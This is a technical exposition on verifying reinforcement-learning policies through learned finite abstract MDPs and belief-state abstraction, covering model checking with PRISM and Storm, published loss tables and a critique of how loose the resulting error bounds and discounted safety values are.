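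$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s),$$

where $O(o \mid s')$ is the probability of the observation in state $s'$. The next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and the new observation, so the belief is a Markov state that summarizes the history.

Suppose one of two doors is safe, and a sensor identifies the safe door correctly with probability 0.8. Starting from even odds, the probability that the left door is safe is 0.8 after one reading for it and 0.94 after two. The belief depends only on $k$, the number of readings for the left door minus the number for the right, and the odds that the left door is safe are $4^k$ to 1. Since $k$ can be any integer, the belief can take infinitely many values even though the environment has only two states.

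An engineer could cap $k$ at 4 in either direction, which leaves nine abstract states. This breaks the Markov property because one contrary reading moves the agent out of the top cell if the uncapped $k$ was 4, but not if it was 6. The error is small, since the belief already exceeds 0.99 there. In larger environments, beliefs have one coordinate per state, and capping a single count no longer works.

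Computing the update also requires the environment's probabilities, which a learning agent doesn't know. The Wasserstein Belief Updater, from *The Wasserstein Believer* (Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues, 2024), learns belief updates through a latent model of the environment. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange and colleagues count it among the methods that build on bisimulation to group states in which the agent behaves similarly under its current policy. If the learned belief is a vector of real numbers, like Dreamer's recurrent vector, it still has to be discretized for model checking.

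### Recalibrating the bounds during learning

In his 2026 position paper, Delgrange argues that training a policy first and verifying it later is unsatisfactory when the environment or the goal keeps changing. He calls current estimators of abstraction error "conservative and often static" because they assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored state space. The Doom study supports the criticism that they are conservative, since its bounds were above 30 while the actual errors were below 0.02. The criticism that they are static applies to any certificate for a policy that is still learning.

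He proposes updating the certificate as the agent collects data. The agent would estimate the abstraction error separately for different parts of the environment and pass the estimates to the verifier and the planner. Where the error is small, the planner could look many steps ahead. Where it is large or unknown, the verifier would mark the region as uncertified. In the warehouse, a prediction of no collisions would then not be enough for the robot to take the shortcut. A falling safety margin could also trigger more data collection or lead the verifier to reject a policy update.

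The paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiments. The hardest part is probably the local estimate, because an estimate for the shortcut needs steps taken there. The robot can collect these only by entering the shortcut or by using a simulator that includes the forklifts.

Delgrange also proposes having a large language model write world models as PRISM programs, without using latent vectors. When an agent meets an unfamiliar situation, the language model would write a candidate program, and a model checker would test it against the specification and return any counterexamples. PRISM and Storm can read such a program directly. The agent would still have to establish how well it matches the environment, and Delgrange acknowledges that the generated programs may be inconsistent.

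## Model checking the finite MDP and reading the result

The model checkers PRISM and Storm can read a hand-written program directly, but a learned finite MDP starts out as a set of neural networks. An engineer has to calculate the MDP's transition probabilities from these networks before a model checker can analyze it.

### From networks to equations

A code with $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible values. The engineer evaluates the transition network for every code $c$, abstract action $b$ and next code $c'$. In a WAE-MDP, each evaluation gives one probability for each bit of $c'$, and the product of these probabilities is the table entry $\bar P(c' \mid c,b)$. The labels need no extra work because they are bits of the code.

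Fixing the latent policy $\bar\pi$ turns the finite MDP into a Markov chain, whose transition probabilities $\bar P_{\bar\pi}(c' \mid c)$ are averages over the policy's actions.

To find the discounted value of failing before the episode ends, the engineer runs value iteration on this chain. It starts from $v_0 = 0$ and repeats

$$v_{k+1}(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \text{ is a failure,} \\ 0 & \text{if } c \text{ ends the episode,} \\ \gamma \sum_{c'} \bar P_{\bar\pi}(c' \mid c)\, v_k(c') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

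After $k$ rounds, the result omits only failures at step $k$ or later, each weighted by at most $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, about 920 rounds bring the error below 0.0001.

A model checker that handles only undiscounted probabilities can compute the same value on a modified chain. The engineer multiplies every transition probability by 0.99 and sends the remaining 0.01 to a new state, "stopped". A failure after $t$ steps then happens only if the process has not stopped during those steps, which has probability $0.99^t$.

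### The size of the explicit model

The largest VAE-MDP, for LunarLander, has 16 bits and five abstract actions. Its full table has

$$65{,}536 \times 5 \times 65{,}536 \approx 2.1 \times 10^{10}$$

entries, which take up 172 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Fixing the policy first leaves $4.3 \times 10^9$ entries, or 34 gigabytes. Every further bit multiplies the size by four. The cut to 14 bits and three actions in 2023 made the full table about 27 times smaller.

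Model checkers usually save memory by storing only the transitions with positive probability. The binary format of Andriushchenko and colleagues does this by listing the possible successors of each state and action. It can also store the values of named variables for every state. An engineer could use these variables to record the bits of each code, which would make the checker's output easier to interpret.

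This format suits a table of counted transitions well. A VAE-MDP's table is built from 200,000 simulated steps, so it has at most 200,000 positive entries. For LunarLander, that is fewer than one in 100,000 of all entries. But the LunarLander table has 327,680 rows, one for each code and action, so many rows must be empty.

The transition network of a WAE-MDP, by contrast, gives every next code a positive probability, so there are no zeros to leave out. The engineer can delete the smallest probabilities in each row and rescale the rest. If the deleted probabilities in every row add up to at most $\tau$, each row changes by at most $\tau$ in total variation, and no discounted reachability value changes by more than $\gamma\tau/(1-\gamma)$. For $\tau = 0.0001$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is 0.0099. No such bound applies to the undiscounted probability of failure, since one of the deleted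 transitions may have been the only route to a failure.

Deleting small probabilities also makes it possible to skip unreachable states. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) starts from a known MDP and builds only the part that a trained policy can reach. A stochastic policy may choose several actions in a state, and the method follows them all. Following only the most probable action gives a smaller model but omits some of the policy's behaviour. Neither approach reduces the number of states in an untrimmed WAE-MDP, because every code can follow every other.

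Storm can also shrink a model by merging bisimilar states. This is unlikely to help much here, because two rows of transition probabilities from a neural network are almost never exactly equal.

Delgrange and colleagues wrote their own value-iteration engine for the 2023 experiments. It uses the networks' encoding of the abstract states and computes discounted properties. Such an engine can compute rows as needed instead of storing the whole table, but it must then repeat the network evaluations in every iteration.

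### The five verified policies

For each control task, Delgrange and colleagues picked the latent policy with the best trade-off between return and losses, so the results describe selected models, not typical ones. All values are for $\gamma = 0.99$.

| Task | Abstract states | Reward loss | Transition loss | Value gap | Discounted failure value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.0050 | 0.400 | 3.71 | 0.0317 |
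| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.0142 | 0.382 | 2.84 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.0348 | 0.649 | 2.22 | 0.0022 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.0207 | 0.131 | 0.04 | 0.0702 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.0267 | 0.540 | 4.33 | 0.0348 |

The number of abstract states is the number of possible codes, including any the encoder never uses. The value gap is the absolute difference between the policy's average discounted reward over runs in the environment and its value in the finite MDP.

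The last column comes from the finite MDP alone. What counts as failure depends on the task. In CartPole, it means reaching an unsafe cart position or pole angle before the episode ends. In MountainCar and Acrobot, it means the episode ends before the agent reaches its goal. In Pendulum, it means the episode ends outside the safe region. For LunarLander, the main text describes failure as reaching an unsafe position or angle, but the formula in the appendix describes it as ending the episode without a safe landing. These two events can have quite different probabilities, because a lander that hovers until time runs out fails only under the formula.

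With rewards between −1/2 and 1/2, discounted values lie between −50 and 50. The largest gap, 4.33, is about 4 per cent of that range, and LunarLander's gap is 0.04 per cent. These results are encouraging, but the range is wide, because a value of 50 requires the highest reward at every step. CartPole's gap of 3.71 could reverse the order of two policies with values of 20 and 23.

CartPole's reward loss of 0.005 per step adds up to at most 0.5, so most of its 3.71 gap probably comes from wrong transitions.

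The gaps also cover only rewards. The table doesn't list an observed failure rate beside the computed one, so it doesn't show whether the failure values are accurate.

### The published losses in the reachability bound

The average gap between true and predicted reachability values is at most $\gamma L_P/(1-\gamma)$, as derived earlier. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is 99 times the transition loss $L_P$.

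| Task | Bound at $\gamma = 0.99$ | Discount factor at which the bound equals 1 |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 39.6 | 0.71 |
| MountainCar | 37.8 | 0.72 |
| Acrobot | 64.3 | 0.61 |
| LunarLander | 13.0 | 0.88 |
| Pendulum | 53.4 | 0.65 |

Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so none of these bounds constrains the failure values. For CartPole, the checker returns 0.03, which is guaranteed to be within 39.6 of the true value on average. The bound on discounted rewards is also uninformative. With the worst-case constant $K_V = 100$, it is about 4,000 for CartPole, although values can differ by at most 100.

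A lower discount factor can make the bound informative, but only for the near future. LunarLander's bound falls just below 1 at a discount factor of 0.88, where a failure 20 steps ahead has a weight of only 0.08. At 0.71, a failure ten steps ahead has a weight of 0.03.

To guarantee an average gap of at most 0.1 at $\gamma = 0.99$, the transition loss must be about 0.001. LunarLander's loss would have to be 130 times smaller and CartPole's almost 400 times smaller. The estimates would also have to be more precise. In 2022, Delgrange and colleagues allowed a sampling error of 0.01, which by itself adds 0.99 to the bound, so even an estimated loss of zero would have guaranteed almost nothing.

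Longer training may not be enough to reach 0.001. For a deterministic process that spends $m$ steps in each cell, the earlier formula gives a loss this low only when $m$ is about 2,000 or when $m = 1$. With $m = 1$, the process enters a new cell at every step and the loss is zero, but this usually requires many more cells.

The bounds for the later room models of Delgrange and colleagues, between 32 and 77, lead to the same conclusion. LunarLander's loss of 0.13, published three years ago, is still the lowest among these verified models.

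### A stronger claim about the losses

Delgrange and colleagues interpret the losses in their VAE-MDP paper much more favourably. They report transition losses between 1/5 and 3/5 and describe these values as "guaranteed to upper bound" the expected bisimulation distance and the value difference. If that were true, a loss of 0.2 would guarantee an average error of at most 0.2.

But their own theorem multiplies the loss by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is at most 1 only if $\gamma \le 1/2$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, losses of 1/5 to 3/5 give bounds of 20 to 59. The factor is also necessary. In the earlier warehouse example, the average gap was 0.50 at $\gamma = 0.999$, although the transition loss was only 0.001. The bisimulation distance is at least as large as this gap, so the loss alone bounds neither the gap nor the distance.

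The 2023 appendix contains a milder version of the claim, that the bisimulation guarantees keep the two models' reachability probabilities close. This would follow from losses near 0.001, but not from the published losses.

The first of two defences of the method is that the sampled loss can overstate the true loss, as explained earlier. But to bring the bounds down to 0.1, the excess would have to make up more than 99 per cent of every loss in the table, which is implausible for CartPole because its physics is deterministic.

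A better reply is that the measured gaps are far smaller than the bounds. The value gaps in the table are at most 4.33, and the predictions for Doom were close to the observed values. Delgrange and colleagues also found that the value gap fell quickly during training, along with the losses. Minimizing the losses therefore seems to produce useful models, even if the bounds are too loose to prove it.

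The loss is nevertheless a poor predictor of the gap. LunarLander has the lowest transition loss and the smallest gap, but Acrobot has the highest loss and the second-smallest gap. A measured gap also comes from testing only one policy, one reward function and one distribution of starting states. It supports a prediction about similar runs, but an engineer could estimate the failure rate directly from those runs. The finite MDP is most useful for questions that the runs can't answer, and the measured gap is weaker evidence on those questions.

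### What discounting does to a safety claim

At $\gamma = 0.99$, a failure at step 200 has weight $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$, and one at step 500 has weight $\approx 0.007$. A low discounted failure value can therefore mean that failures are rare or that they happen late.

LunarLander's published value of 0.0702 would result if 7 per cent of runs failed at the first step and the rest never failed, but it would also result if every run failed at step 264. We can't determine from this value alone how often runs fail or when.

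If all failures happen within the first $H$ steps, a discounted value of $v$ corresponds to a failure probability between $v$ and $v/\gamma^H$. For CartPole with a limit of 200 steps, that range is 3 to 24 per cent.

Time limits make the numbers even harder to interpret. In the standard version of Acrobot, an episode ends after 500 steps if the agent hasn't reached the goal. A failure, as the table defines it, can then happen only at step 500, where it contributes 0.0066 to the value, so a value of 0.0022 would mean that a third of the episodes fail. But the code doesn't record elapsed time, so the finite MDP can represent the limit only as a random event. If it ends an unsuccessful run with probability 1/500 at each step, a failure contributes 0.165 on average, and a value of 0.0022 corresponds to a failure rate of 1.3 per cent. Adding elapsed time to the code would remove the ambiguity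 but require many more states.

An engineer can instead drop the discount and ask for the probability of failure within $H$ steps, which value iteration computes in about $H$ rounds. The derivation of the average bound also works without discounting. Each step adds at most $L_P$ to the average gap, which gives

$$\Delta_H \le H L_P.$$

This addresses the safety question directly, but the bound is no easier to satisfy. To guarantee an average gap of at most 0.1 for 200 steps, the transition loss must be at most 0.0005, whereas CartPole's loss gives a bound of 80.

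Raising the discount factor has a similar effect. At $\gamma = 0.9999$, a failure at step 200 is weighted by 0.98, so the discounted value is close to the true probability. But the bound grows to 9,999 times the transition loss.

Discounting is less of a problem when the query is about success, meaning reaching a goal without entering a hazard. It can only lower the value of success, so a discounted value of 0.9 means that the policy succeeds with probability at least 0.9. Discounting can also lower the value of entering a hazard, which makes a policy look safer than it is. The success query is therefore the better choice when discounting is unavoidable, but it gives slow policies low values. A policy that always reaches the goal safely at step 200 has a value of only 0.13, which is a valid lower bound but too loose to be of much use.

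### Properties checked and properties that could be

Many other queries reduce to reachability, and Delgrange and colleagues describe two standard reductions. For a formula built from smaller formulas, the checker finds the states that satisfy the smaller ones and treats those states as targets. For a condition on the order of events, it combines the finite MDP with an automaton, a small state machine that tracks the relevant part of the history.

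Suppose a robot must visit a pick-up point and then a drop-off point. The automaton needs three states: nothing done, package collected and package delivered. Combining it with a finite MDP of 16,384 states gives 49,152 states, and the query becomes the probability of reaching "package delivered". If the automaton restarts with every episode, the transition loss stays the same, because the labels of the next abstract state determine the automaton's next state. The average bound therefore still applies.

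A query can use only labels that the engineer chose before training. In CartPole, these are a cart position of at least 1.5 and a pole angle of at least 0.15 radians. A limit on the cart's speed would need another label and a newly trained model. The published label definitions contain no absolute values, so taken literally they flag a pole that leans too far one way but not the other. This may be a misprint, but model checking would not reveal such an error in a label.

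Undiscounted specifications are harder to guarantee from data because, as shown earlier, a rare failure missing from the sample can change the answer completely. Discounting limits this effect. If a machine fails with probability one in a million at each step, it is certain to fail eventually, but its discounted failure value at $\gamma = 0.99$ is only 0.0001. Delgrange notes that policies for general specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), a standard language for conditions on the order of events, are intractable to learn, while some discounted logics keep much of LTL's expressive power and allow PAC guarantees. He adds that reinforcement learning research has largely overlooked these discounted logics.

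The published checks cover only a small part of what is possible. The 2022 experiments measured only losses and returns. The 2023 experiments checked one discounted reachability query per task, always for a fixed latent policy. They used no automaton for an ordering condition and did not search for the best or worst policy in the finite MDP. The room-based work comes closest to such a search because its planner chooses the best exits, but the policies inside the rooms stay fixed.
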